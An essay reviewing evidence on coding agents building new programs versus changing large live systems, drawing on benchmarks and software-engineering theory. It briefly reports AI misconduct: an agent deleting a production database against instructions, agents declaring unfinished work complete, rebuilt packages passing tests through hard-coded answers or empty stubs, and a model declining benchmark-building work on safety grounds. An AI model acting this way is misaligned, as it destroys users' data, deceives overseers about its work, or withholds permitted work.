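# Automating software engineering: building new products and modifying large live systems

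## What building new software and changing a live system each involve

Software engineering is the work of writing programs and keeping them useful once people rely on them. Most software development consists of changing existing code, according to Martin Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024). Since 2025, coding agents have taken on a growing share of both kinds of work. Simon Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* explains that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent is a language model that does this by reading files, editing code and running commands until it reports that the task is done. A model by itself only produces text, so it needs a program, called a harness, to supply the tools, files and instructions. Claude Code and Codex are two well-known harnesses.

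Charity Majors (2026), who works at the developer-tools company Honeycomb, dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*, Majors judges that AI has since written code about as good as the median engineer's, at least for common patterns, and much faster and more cheaply. Engineers widely report less success when an agent has to change a large system while people are using it. This difference needs checking as well as explaining, because changing such a system involves several difficulties at once.

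A job for an agent normally begins with a specification, a written statement of what the software must do. Programmers check whether the code meets it by writing tests, small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. Each test passes or fails without anyone having to read the code. A finished change goes to the rest of the team as a pull request, a proposal to merge the new code into the main version. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes how colleagues discuss the proposal line by line while automated checks run against it.

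Continuous integration means automatically building and testing each proposed change, though Fowler reserves the term for teams in which every programmer merges work into the main version at least once a day. In Fowler's example, a programmer adds a feature that calls an existing function while a colleague moves some of that function's logic elsewhere. The colleague corrects every call to the function except the new one, which they can't see yet. A test fails, and the repair takes a few minutes. Once the checks pass, deployment puts the new version on the machines where people use it. A live system, or production system, is software that serves real users or holds real data while engineers are changing it.

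### Discount codes in two shops

Suppose a company is building a new online shop and wants it to accept discount codes. This is greenfield work, which *SWE-Clar* (2026) defines as building software from scratch instead of modifying an existing codebase. The specification might contain just four rules: a customer may enter one code at the checkout, the code takes off a percentage or a fixed sum, codes expire, and the total never drops below zero. The agent adds a table of codes to the database, writes a function to calculate the price, puts a box on the checkout page and writes tests, such as one checking that a 25% code turns €40 into €30. It can store the discount in any form that works. If the design works badly, the agent can delete the database and start over, because the database holds only made-up orders.

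Researchers can reproduce this setting almost exactly. NL2Repo-Bench, one of the benchmarks in *CodeSpec* (2026), has 104 tasks. In each, an agent gets a requirements document and an empty workspace and has to produce a whole Python project.

The job is still not trivial, because those four sentences don't specify whether the discount covers delivery charges or what a customer gets back after returning half an order. *SWE-Clar* is a benchmark for handling such gaps. Its 100 tasks come from real freelance jobs on the marketplace Upwork, each with at least $4,000 in payments, and the agent has to clarify what the client wants as well as write the code. The benchmark is based on the observation that developers can misunderstand complex requirements even after the client has answered their questions. Because the shop hasn't opened yet, though, a wrong guess only means redoing some of the work.

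Suppose the same four-sentence specification applies to a shop that has been trading for ten years. Its database holds every order it has ever taken. Three other teams read that database directly: finance for the monthly accounts, the warehouse for packing, and customer service for its own refund program. Customers check out at all hours.

An agent or engineer now has to find out what the shop already does. *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) makes separating what the system does from what the team believes it should do the first step in any brownfield project, meaning one where substantial code already exists. Suppose the shop has never officially offered discounts, but customer-service staff have given them for years by adding an order line with a negative price and the label "goodwill". No document mentions this. A new pricing function that rejects negative prices would satisfy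 the specification and pass its tests, but it would stop staff from giving these discounts.

The shared database creates more hidden problems of this kind. Customer service's refund program pays back the list price of whatever a customer returns, which is correct until discount codes are added. A customer buys two mugs at €20 each with a 25% code, pays €30, sends one mug back and receives €20 for something that cost €15. The fault appears in a program that nobody changed, in a repository (the store of a project's code and its history) that the agent may never have opened. *Integration Database* (2004), a short note on Fowler's website, warned that a database shared by several applications ties them together and makes each one riskier to change. O'Reilly's *Decomposing the Database* adds that a team may know that outsiders can read its database and still not know which parts they use.

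Once developers know how the live system behaves, they have to preserve that behaviour. An order without a code must have the same total as before the change, to the cent. If the old program rounds the tax on each line of an order and the new function rounds only the sum, three lines that each carry 33.4 cents of tax come to 99 cents in the old program and one euro in the new one. That one-cent difference is a regression, something that worked before a change and fails after it, and the finance department will find it when the accounts no longer match.

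The team also has to convert ten years of orders, which lack the discount field that the new program requires. Setting the field to zero for every old order would leave out the goodwill lines, which were also discounts, and finance would like one figure that covers both these and new discounts. The conversion program therefore has to pick out the goodwill lines and avoid negative lines that record something else, such as credits for returned packaging. New orders also keep arriving while it runs. If the conversion goes wrong, the team can't restore the orders from its version history, which Fowler points out can hold the layout of the database and some test data, but not the production data.

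Engineers can switch off the unopened shop for an afternoon, but the trading shop has to keep running, so they update it one server at a time. For a while, the old and new versions both run on the same database, and a customer may load the checkout page from the old version and submit it to the new one. Many teams also release the new version to a small share of customers before the rest.

Finally, the team needs to be able to return the live system to its previous version, which is called a rollback. With good automation, this takes minutes. But if 400 customers have used a discount code before anyone notices a fault, their orders stay in the database after the rollback. The old program can't read the discount field, so it shows a total of €40 for an order that cost €30. The team therefore has to make sure in advance that the old program can handle data written by the new one.

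The payments company Stripe made a real change of this kind when it let customers hold several subscriptions instead of one. Simon Willison's Weblog (2023) summarises the method, which began by writing each change to both the old and the new tables. Stripe's *Online Migrations at Scale* reports hundreds of millions of stored subscriptions. It says the stored values had to be accurate and the service had to remain available throughout, conditions that don't apply to a product that has not launched.

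### Age, size and use

One shop's system is new, small and idle, while the other's is old, large and live. Each of these three differences brings its own difficulty and can occur without the others, though people tend to treat them as one because old systems are usually large and in use.

The difficulty with existing code is knowing how it behaves and why. Osmani (2026), in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, describes brownfield systems as those whose repository no longer fully accounts for how they behave, because part of the explanation is in people's heads, in older services and in what other teams have come to expect. Majors complains that nobody can safely throw code away because it has had to serve as the record of developers' intentions, users' expectations and past bugs. The code's age matters less. Osmani mentions the view that even new code is brownfield if an agent wrote it without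 a person making each decision.

Size is a separate difficulty, because an agent working in a large codebase has to find the relevant files among thousands and keep its edits consistent across them. This would be hard even with perfect documentation. *LoLBench* (2026) isolates the problem fairly well. Its tasks come from software of at least 50,000 lines, and in each task the original developers' pull request changed at least 1,000 lines across ten or more files. The agent works on a copy that is not in live use, so breaking it only results in a low score. Large new programs pose a similar problem. *CodeSpec* attributes its small gains on the hardest build-from-scratch tasks to the difficulty of coordinating larger sets of requirements.

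A trial at Wisedocs, a company that processes medical claims, helps separate the effect of a job's size from the effect of the code's age. Linkov (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on New vs Legacy Codebases*, describes giving agents one bounded piece of the company's pipeline to rebuild. The pipeline had more than six years of history and was spread over some ten repositories. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 took three hours of back-and-forth and made ten major mistakes. In later reruns Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 needed one extra iteration, and Opus 4.8 essentially solved the task in one attempt. Linkov then gave GPT-5.5 the whole refactor as a broad goal. After about ten minutes the agent reported that it had finished, but it had written some 2,000 lines of scaffolding without the parts that were supposed to do the work. The code was equally old in both jobs, so age alone cannot explain the result.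 The second job was far bigger and had looser instructions. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two jobs used different models and these are one engineer's trials.

Live systems are hard to change because mistakes can do real damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with an agent on the coding platform Replit. On the ninth day, by Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the production database despite repeated instructions in capital letters. The application was only days old, with no long history to understand and no other teams to consult, and greater skill at reading large codebases would not have saved the data. Siddiqi (2026), in *The system around the code*, classes the case as a lapse in basic engineering hygiene. The remedy supports that view, since it separated the development setup from the production one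 so that development work could not affect production.

Changes to live systems are also harder to check. Beckett (2026), in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering*, gives the example of changing the layout of a database that spans many machines while it serves live traffic. A command that is right on a quiet day can be catastrophic during a partial outage, and no test suite can establish beforehand whether it is safe. Engineers find out slowly whether the change worked, sometimes only through an incident, an unplanned failure that someone has to resolve.

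A comparison between "new" and "old" projects that holds nothing else fixed therefore provides little evidence of why an agent did worse on the old one. The possible causes also need different remedies, since better search helps an agent work in a large codebase but doesn't make up for a missing backup.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of the claim about agents is that they can build software but cannot safely change live systems. The weak version is that they can do both, but changing a live system takes more human work and more safeguards.

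The essay *Why AI Agents Cannot Change Software Systems* (2026) comes close to the strong form and extends it to existing systems in general. It argues that language models produce plausible continuations of text, which is often enough for writing new code, because that work is local and additive and can extend a familiar pattern. It calls changing a system "transformative" because the change spreads through components that depend on one another and through data that earlier versions of the program wrote. According to the essay, predicting these effects requires reasoning about causes, which language models cannot do.

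The essay describes the work well, and the refund program above fits its description. Its conclusion about models is much weaker. It infers what models can never accomplish from how they generate text, and the work on agents that it lists dates from 2023 and 2024. According to the essay, agents also manage parts of the job only in controlled demonstrations, on code tens of lines long. The rebuilt piece of the Wisedocs pipeline is hard to reconcile with that claim, although rebuilding part of a system differs from changing it while it handles live traffic.

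Beckett offers a better argument, based on training, for something near the strong form. Models became good at code largely because a computer can easily score millions of attempts by running tests. Nobody can score millions of attempts at converting a live database, since each needs a real system, real traffic and hours of waiting. A year earlier, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) raised a related problem in *How to fully automate software engineering*. They argued that it is easy to grade a pull request against a thorough set of tests, but far harder to grade whether the code is maintainable or whether its author avoided "trapdoor decisions". This is a reason to expect a gap, but it doesn't show how wide the gap is or how far skill at ordinary coding carries over. Beckett also accepts that taking measurements at each step of a staged release partly makes up for the missing check.

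Osmani's position is a fair example of the weak form. On this view, engineers can use agents in an old codebase if somebody first learns its hidden constraints and then proves that the change broke none of them. An unsupervised agent may deliver something that "works" but has the wrong design and brittle tests. The weak form would be too easy to satisfy if it meant only that live systems need more safeguards than new projects, because that is also true when humans do the engineering. Osmani recalls that teams modernised old systems piecemeal, with heavy testing, well before agents existed. The weak form is specific to agents only if it means that people must still do much of the additional work themselves.

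Evidence about agents has to be tested against both forms of the claim, because different findings would refute each. If agents consistently changed live systems without causing more harm than competent engineers do, that would refute the strong form but not the weak one. Settling the weak form would require measuring the human effort and safeguards behind each change. The strong form also claims that agents can build new software, and failures on large new programs would undermine that part.

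## Building a program from a written specification

The strong claim assumes that agents can build new software. Researchers can test this fairly easily, because the whole job can be done in an empty folder and a computer can grade the result. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 17 such jobs, and the instructions printed in the paper show how a build proceeds.

### From an empty folder to a submission

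An agent starts with a requirements document, which describes what the program must do, and an interface contract, which specifies the names, arguments and error types that other programs will rely on when they call it. One task is to write a parser for TOML, a configuration file format. The parser's caller may supply a function that converts decimal fractions, so that 0.982492 becomes an exact decimal number instead of Python's usual binary approximation. The parser must not use this function for whole numbers. If the function returns a list, the parser must raise a different error from the one it raises for malformed TOML.

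The agent reads both documents before writing any code, then chooses a design. The contract leaves it free to pick the algorithms and decide how to divide the program into files. The agent writes a first version, runs it and reads the output. If the program crashes, the error message usually points to a file and a line, so the agent edits that part and tries again. Once the program runs, the agent has to check whether it behaves correctly. It can't see the tests that decide its score, known as hidden tests, so it writes its own from the requirements. For the parser, it might parse "a = 1" and "b = 1.0" with a decimal converter and check that only b becomes a decimal.

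The agent can repeat this loop as often as it wants within two hours. To submit, it writes a one-line file, and a session that ends without that file scores zero. The judging program then copies the folder into a fresh environment with no network connection and runs the hidden tests there. It doesn't install, build or repair anything.

An agent's results depend partly on how it alternates between editing and testing. *NL2Repo-Bench* (December 2025), the benchmark of 104 Python projects mentioned earlier, tracked the order of agents' actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model at the time, tended to run the tests straight after each edit. Some other models made repeated edits without running anything, and errors accumulated. Others quit too soon. Qwen3-Thinking reported that it had finished after fewer than 100 steps on 49% of the tasks. GPT-5 never reported finishing on 84.5% of them, often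 because it had stopped to ask whether to proceed and nobody was there to answer. Many of the finished projects failed because their files couldn't import one another, even where the code inside each file was correct.

This kind of work suits an agent because no earlier decision limits the design, the requirements are written down, and a failed attempt wastes some computing time but harms nobody. It also suits training, because people can create and score practice tasks in bulk, which Beckett argues nobody can do for changes to live systems. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes a pipeline that turned public projects into 10,159 build-from-scratch tasks with automatic scoring. Training on the better attempts at about half of these tasks raised the NL2Repo-Bench score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 23.8% to 46.4%.

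### Seventeen programs, marked all or nothing

Agents only recently became good at building programs from written specifications. *Commit0*, a benchmark published in 2025, found that agents could pass some of a software library's tests but none could reproduce a whole library. In NL2Repo-Bench's first results, from December 2025, the best combination of model and harness passed 40.2% of the tests on average, and no model completed more than five of the 104 projects. By November 2026, *From Repositories to Training Environments* listed Claude Opus 5 at 75.3% on the same benchmark.

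Zero2Repo, from October 2026, is stricter, because a task counts as solved only if the program passes every hidden test. The 17 tasks come from real open-source projects, which were renamed. Nine are in Python and the rest are in TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig. They range from a one-time password generator, with 80 hidden tests, to a memory store for agents, with 585. The researchers blocked code-hosting sites and stopped agents from installing the original software.

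The evaluation covered 18 combinations of model and harness, with one run per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 15 of the 17 tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 in OpenCode, another harness. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 15 minutes and less than $5 per task. It failed narrowly on the other two, passing 505 of 507 tests for a program that reads and writes YAML and 308 of 320 for a library of navigation filters. No combination solved the navigation library. The two lowest-scoring models solved one task each.

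Both leading models did worse in a different harness. GPT-6 Astra solved 12 tasks in OpenCode, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 11 in Claude Code. A single run per task isn't enough to tell whether the harness or luck caused the three-task difference. In OpenCode, GPT-6 Astra solved the YAML task it had missed in Codex but missed four others, each by 1.5% of the tests or less.

Near misses were common further down the table too. Out of 306 runs, 172 failed. Of the 121 failed runs that the judge fully tested, 95 passed at least 90% of the hidden tests. The other 51 failed runs never received a complete verdict, mostly because the agent ran out of time or stopped without submitting. All-or-nothing marking gives both groups a zero, although a developer would much rather receive a program that passes 387 of 388 tests than no program. However, the agent submitted the near miss as complete, with no indication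 of which rule was wrong.

The agents may have succeeded partly by recalling existing code. Yang and colleagues deliberately drew the first 11 tasks from long-established projects, such as the language toolkit NLTK, whose code the models had very probably seen in training. In their per-task counts, agents succeeded in 100 of 198 runs on those tasks (51%) and in 34 of 108 on the other six (31%). The groups also differ in programming language, which may affect the results, since the second includes all the C and Zig tasks and only one that uses Python. GPT-6 Astra in Codex did almost equally well on both groups, solving ten of the 11 famous tasks and five of the other six. Recall of famous code therefore can't explain most of its score. However, six tasks is a small sample, and those projects were also public, so the model may have seen their code too.

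The researchers also refined the tasks before release. A strong agent attempted each one in up to four rounds, and reviewers corrected any rule that the tests enforced but the documents left out. This makes the marking fair, but it also means that the agents being evaluated worked from unusually clean specifications.

The scores date from 18 October 2026, so they include no model released since. Yang and colleagues also left out Claude Fable 5.1 because it sometimes declined to continue for safety reasons while they were building the tasks.

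### Larger programs

A much bigger study from the same month gives a gloomier picture. Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Repository Engineering via Agent-Native Reusable Code Primitives*, took 522 popular Python packages, deleted the code that did the work and had 13 models rebuild it. Their score gives partial credit:

score = (tests the rebuilt package passes − tests an empty package passes) ÷ (tests the original passes − tests an empty package passes)

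A score of 1 means the rebuilt package passes as many tests as the original, and 0 means it passes no more than an empty package. Subtracting the tests that an empty package passes matters for a package like pandera, which checks tables of data. The original passes 1,807 tests and an empty version passes 1,577, so an agent can add only 230. One rebuild added about five and scored 0.022.

The best model, GPT-5.6-terra, averaged 0.318. It matched the original on 8.8% of the packages and scored zero on 41%. The average over all 13 models fell 10.3-fold, from 0.393 on the smallest packages, which have about six modules (files of Python code), to 0.038 on the largest, which have about 119. GPT-5.6-terra's average fell about fourfold.

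Other measurements of new builds point the same way. The first two rows below use NL2Repo-Bench's own grouping by lines of code, and the other two define size in other ways:

| Source | Model | Measure | Smallest programs | Largest programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NL2Repo-Bench*, December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | Tests passed | 51.8% (up to 1,500 lines) | 25.1% (4,000 lines or more) |
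| *CodeSpec*, July 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code | Tests passed | 62.0% (under 1,500 lines) | 19.3% (over 4,000 lines) |
| Jin and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-5.6-terra | Score from 0 to 1 | 0.525 (about 6 modules) | 0.129 (about 119 modules) |
| *From Repositories to Training Environments*, November 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Programs fully correct | 23.0% (lowest fifth by scope) | 13.4% (highest fifth by scope) |

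The last row shows the mildest decline. Its measure of scope combines lines of code with the number of outside libraries, and the pipeline started only from projects with fewer than 40,000 lines of Python.

Under all-or-nothing marking, larger programs are harder partly because they have more features to get right, even if each feature is no harder to build. Suppose an agent gets each feature right 98% of the time, independently of the others. A Zero2Repo task describes about eight features on average, and the agent would get all eight right in 85% of attempts. With fifty features, that falls to 36%.

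That can't explain the first three rows. With partial credit, an agent that gets 98% of the features right should score about 98% at any size. Either individual parts must go wrong more often, or one fault must make many parts fail at once. Jin and colleagues' breakdown of the zeros supports the second explanation. GPT-5.6-terra scored zero on 214 packages. In 145 of these cases, it had left modules unwritten, or the package failed on import or didn't match its interface when the tests loaded. (The researchers attributed another 35 zeros to the test environment, not the model.) Haystack, a package with 298 modules, is an extreme case. Its components register themselves in a shared index, and the package won't load if that index is incomplete. The agent therefore scored zero out of 5,876 tests, however good its individual modules were.

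Better checking helps less as programs grow. *CodeSpec* turns the written requirements into checks that the agent can run while it works. This raised the share of tests passed by 8.0 percentage points on small programs, 4.3 on medium ones and 1.1 on large ones, compared with the best rival method in each size group.

### Why one study looks so much better than the other

The gap widens when both results are marked the same way. Zero2Repo gives no partial credit, so GPT-6 Astra's 88% should be compared with GPT-5.6-terra's 8.8% of packages fully matched, not its average score of 0.318. The agents in the 522-package study also had an advantage, because they could run the project's own tests while they worked and had up to five attempts at each module. Some abused this advantage. Two reviewers inspected 120 rebuilt packages with scores above zero and judged that 13 passed tests through hard-coded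 answers or empty stand-ins for the real code.

Stronger models account for some of the difference. The two studies had no models in common, and Zero2Repo's were mostly newer. They solved between one and 15 of its 17 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved two, so the tasks are not easy for every current model. But weak models can't explain all of the difference. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.3% on NL2Repo-Bench and only 0.237 on the 522 packages, although both benchmarks involve building Python projects from scratch and give partial credit. The lower score may understate what Opus 5 can do. In the 522-package study, it trailed the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, and every model ran at its provider's default reasoning effort, whereas Zero2Repo used high effort throughout.

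Project size explains more of the difference in results. In NL2Repo-Bench, 72 of the 104 projects have fewer than about 4,000 lines, while the median package in the larger study has 30 modules. Within Zero2Repo, an average of about four of the 18 combinations failed each of the four tasks with the fewest groups of hidden tests (four or five), compared with 13 for the six tasks with ten or more groups.

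Yet even on packages of about six modules, GPT-5.6-terra scored only 0.525. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the instructions. Zero2Repo's documents state each rule in prose, including how to handle invalid input, while Jin and colleagues gave agents the package's interface and tests, so the agents had to infer the rules. Neither study gave the same models the same programs with each kind of instruction, which would be necessary to measure the effect.

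### Starting from existing components

Agents can reuse existing code when building a large program, as human developers usually do. Jin and colleagues built a library of 1,424 components, most of them extracted from existing repositories. Each component has its own tests, and a language model rewrites it to fit the package being built. With the library and an added step for diagnosing failures, GPT-5.6-terra's average score rose from 0.318 to 0.513, and the share of packages it fully matched rose from 8.8% to 22.6%. On the largest packages, its score rose from 0.129 to 0.338.

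Copying components in unchanged did not help. That version scored 0.343, against 0.347 for the same setup with no library, and did clearly worse on the largest packages (0.060 against 0.135). Even with adaptation, 84 of the 522 packages scored lower than without the library. The rebuilt version of markdown, which converts lightly formatted text into web pages, passed 74 of 111 tests without the library and 9 with it. The borrowed text-processing code looked relevant but apparently didn't fit the way markdown registers its extensions.

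The headline gain also somewhat overstates the benefit of reuse, because some components came from the project the agent was rebuilding. When the researchers excluded those, the average fell to 0.474, and the score on the largest packages fell to 0.221. With a library drawn entirely from other repositories, the agent still scored 0.453, well above the 0.318 that the model scored alone. Reuse therefore helps with larger programs, but it brings back some of the work that starting from an empty folder avoids, because borrowed code comes with assumptions about its surroundings that somebody has to find and change.

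### What "good at greenfield work" can mean

On this evidence, the best agents of October 2026 are very good at building small programs from complete specifications. They usually pass every test, and when they don't, they tend to fail only a few. These benchmarks don't provide enough evidence for broader claims.

One reason for caution is that the specifications are complete. NL2Repo-Bench and Zero2Repo both derived theirs from finished programs, so whoever wrote the requirements could check any question about behaviour against the program. NL2Repo-Bench's documents average nearly 19,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and list every function that the tests use. A company planning a new product has no finished version to consult. It is more likely to provide something like the four sentences about discount codes, which leaves the agent or its user to make decisions that were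 already made in the benchmark specifications.

Starting from nothing does not necessarily make a job easy. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on 20 programming projects, some of which supplied part of the code while others began with an empty folder. Only 27% of submissions passed. Codex with GPT-5 had an execution score of 79 out of 100 on projects with code supplied and 69 on those without, while Codex with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66 and 32. The two groups contained different projects, so the comparison is loose. But existing code could plausibly help, since it settles the program's structure and shows the agent what the author intended.

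Agents do much worse on large programs than on small ones, even when there are no users, stored data or undocumented behavior to preserve. So if an agent fails at a change spread across a hundred modules of an old system, the cause may be the system's size rather than its age or its users. The same agent might well have failed to build a new program that big.

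## Working out what existing code must keep doing

Benchmark builders can write a specification by studying a finished program. Anyone changing an old system also has a finished program, but rarely a specification that matches it, so they have to study the program and ask the people who work with it to find out what it must keep doing.

In *Characterization Testing*, Michael Feathers recalls fixing a bug as a new programmer, after which users complained because they had come to depend on the old behaviour. He concludes that a system in production "becomes its own specification". Under Hyrum's law, which Google engineers named after their colleague Hyrum Wright, once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever the documentation promises.

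*Software Engineering at Google* gives the example of a hash table, a common way to store a set of items. When a programmer loops over the items, the programming language doesn't guarantee their order. People write code that relies on the order anyway, sometimes without knowing it, because a library may send the items in that order to another program. Some languages shuffle the order to prevent this, but some code now uses the shuffling as a crude source of random numbers and would break if it were removed. A team can't use Hyrum's Law to decide which behaviours matter, though, and if it preserved all of them it could never change anything.

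The computer scientist Meir Lehman studied the problem using data on how systems grow, beginning with IBM's OS/360 operating system in the late 1960s. *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management* (Lehman and Ramil, 2001) distinguishes two types of program. An S-type program is acceptable if it satisfies a formal specification. An E-type program does a job in the real world and is acceptable only while the people who depend on it are satisfied. The TOML parser from the build-from-scratch benchmark is close to S-type, while the ten-year-old shop is E-type.

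*Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* sets out Lehman's eight laws of software evolution, which concern E-type programs. Under four of them, people must keep adapting a program they use or it will satisfy them less and less, its complexity grows unless somebody works to reduce it, its functions have to keep expanding, and its quality appears to decline if nobody adapts it to changing surroundings. The other four describe development as a self-regulating feedback process, with a fairly steady pace of work and a similar amount of new material in each release. "Laws" is a strong word for these claims, since Lehman conceded that even the best data set had only about twenty points and that he chose the term partly on intuition. Later data from several companies were consistent with six of the eight.

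Lehman pointed out that the assumptions programmers make as they work become properties of the program, although nobody records them. When the world changes, some of these assumptions stop being true, like the refund program's assumption that customers always paid the list price. So preserving old behaviour is not always right either, and someone has to know why it is there.

### Naur's argument and a reader that never tires

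In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers' main product is their own understanding of how a program deals with the world, and that code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of knowledge that lets someone do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

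Naur's main evidence came from work on a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. Group B had the full code, extensive design notes and personal advice from group A. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler and would have ruined its simple structure. The documentation discussed those facilities at length. Group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions that used the existing facilities. Other programmers later took over without group A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

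According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program can explain which real-world activity each part corresponds to and why that part is the way it is. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and therefore where the change belongs. Naur considered a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up, even if the program kept running. He thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documentation alone and recommended that a new team discard the code and solve the problem afresh.

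A coding agent can read all the code, every recorded change and every ticket (a logged request or bug report) faster than any programmer could in 1985. Naur's philosophical reason for "impossible" is weak when applied to such an agent. He argued that nobody can write rules for recognising the relevant resemblances, just as nobody can for faces or tunes. But computers now recognise faces and tunes by learning from examples, without anyone writing the rules. Language models learn from examples too, so his argument gives no reason to think they can't recognise that a new demand resembles an old one. The compiler story is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Group B had the information it needed but failed to apply it, and a more thorough reader might have done better.

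An agent can't read what nobody wrote down. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), people who build coding agents reported that much of the knowledge their projects needed had never been recorded. One said that a developer can ask a colleague why some code looks as it does, "but the model has no way to ask". *PRAXIS* (2026) describes an agreement between software components that appeared in neither the requirement nor the source code. An agent confidently submitted a well-formed implementation that failed every test.

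*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) suggests that missing knowledge should not get too much of the blame for agents' failures. It found that notes about a repository did not help agents, and it examined failures where the agent missed by only one to four tests. In one, the task called for renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. The paper attributes these near misses to a lack of engineering skill, since no missing fact about the project would have fixed them. However, benchmark tasks are supposed to be solvable from what the agent is given, so they probably depend on less unwritten knowledge than a company's own systems do. Naur's argument now works best as a claim about missing information, and how much is missing will differ from team to team.

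### Gathering context

An agent usually starts by searching the code for words from the request. It opens the files it finds, follows calls into other files, and may read the project's history or run the program. Everything it reads must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can work with at one time.

*ContextBench* (2026) measured how well agents find and read the code they need. Experts marked the code that a developer would need for each of 1,136 tasks, and the researchers recorded which lines agents opened. On a 500-task subset, GPT-5 in a very simple harness opened 61% of the marked lines on average, and only 30% of the lines it opened were marked. More elaborate search tools did not consistently improve on this. Agents also often opened the right code but did not use it in their final change. The models all date from 2025, so current agents may search better.

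Reading more does not fully solve the problem. One participant in the practitioner study kept the context as small as possible to avoid confusing the agent. Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a browser simulator with over a million lines of code, had a related problem in March and April 2025. After several good results in a row, an agent would go badly wrong, perhaps because its context had overflowed. Restarting it with the same instructions fixed this.

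The relevant code may also be in a different repository. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) tested agents on 120 real changes that each involved at least two repositories. The best combination, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, completed 42.5%. In 26 of its 69 failures, it missed a necessary change or wrongly decided that a repository needed none. When asked to add a feature to the Go, Python and Ruby versions of a library made by the company Sentry, it added the feature only to the Go version.

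*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi et al., November 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded on 58.5% of a different set of 171 such tasks. In one, a login service merges several cookies into a single header. The repair works only if the login service keeps the cookies as a list and the program that receives them sends each one on separately. Mismatches of this kind were the most common type of failure. But when the agent was asked to make the change on only one side, with both repositories still available, success rose only to 64.6%, so much of the difficulty does not come from working across repositories. Both benchmarks also gave the agent the repositories it needed, whereas the agent changing the shop's prices might have no access to the refund program.

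A project's change history shows what developers altered and sometimes why. If they settled the reason in a conversation, the history contains only the result. Documents can also be out of date, and an outdated wiki page contributed to one of the Amazon incidents described later. A model's training can mislead it in the same way. While working on jsdom, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numbered constant that isn't in the current web standard, because older parts of the standard had similar constants.

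Running the code avoids relying on stale descriptions, but it shows only what happens with the inputs somebody tries. An agent's own tests can also repeat its misunderstanding. In one task used by Wang and colleagues, the sending and receiving programs were supposed to exchange structured information about an error. The agent made both programs use plain text instead, then wrote tests that expected plain text, and the tests passed.

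*When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) tested models without most of these sources of context. It asked five models, mostly from 2025, to modernise 100 old WordPress files one at a time without changing their behaviour. The models couldn't run anything or see the code that called each file. Under the newer version of the PHP language, 83 of the original files passed every hidden check, compared with 59 after the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, rewrote them.

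In one file, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a function raise an exception where callers expected it to return an error object, and nothing in the file showed that this mattered. Most of the damage, though, came from files that no longer loaded or that crashed, which an agent able to run them would probably have noticed. Restoring the original of every file that failed PHP's syntax check raised the best result to 69, which was 14 lower than the result of leaving all the files unchanged.

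### Existing code against new instructions

An agent that has read the right code still has to decide whether a pattern in it is a requirement or an accident. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this decision in *Precedent or Intent?*, using 5,625 runs, most of them on a small task-management web application they built for the study. The application had six endpoints, which are addresses where other programs can request or change data. Three were for tasks and three for projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add another task endpoint.

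The researchers studied six choices that the agent could make either way, such as returning a task's ID as the number 1 or as the text "1". The hidden tests accepted either option. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol ran in Codex. Each condition had 15 runs.

In the first stage, the researchers removed all six existing endpoints to find out what agents do by default. All four agents preferred the same option for every choice, in 359 of 360 runs. In the second stage, the endpoints were back, and the task description told agents to follow existing conventions. When all six endpoints used the opposite option, agents abandoned their default in 359 of 360 runs. The researchers then rewrote only some of the files to use a designated alternative:

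| Files using the alternative | Agents adopting it when these were task files | Agents adopting it when these were project files |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 21% | 0% |
| 2 of 3 | 49% | 0% |
| 3 of 3 | 96% | 4% |

The agents had not simply overlooked the project files. Sonnet 4.6 had them in view in all 45 runs that tested project files with text IDs, and in 22 of those runs it explicitly discussed the conflict before following the task files. When two of the three task files used text IDs, GPT-6-sol copied the IDs in none of 15 runs or in all 15, depending on which two files used them. The study doesn't explain why.

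In the third stage, all six endpoints used one option and the researchers wanted the other. They tested two of the six choices with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6-sol. Without guidance, no run produced the desired version. When the researchers gave the agents a written rule and told them it took precedence over existing code, 59 of 60 runs succeeded. When they instead gave a code snippet of the desired version, without telling the agents it took precedence, 38 of 60 runs succeeded, and Sonnet 4.6 failed to switch to text IDs in all 15 attempts. The agents thus followed existing code over new guidance mainly when the guidance was just an example. In four open-source projects, adding a written rule to the harness's instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

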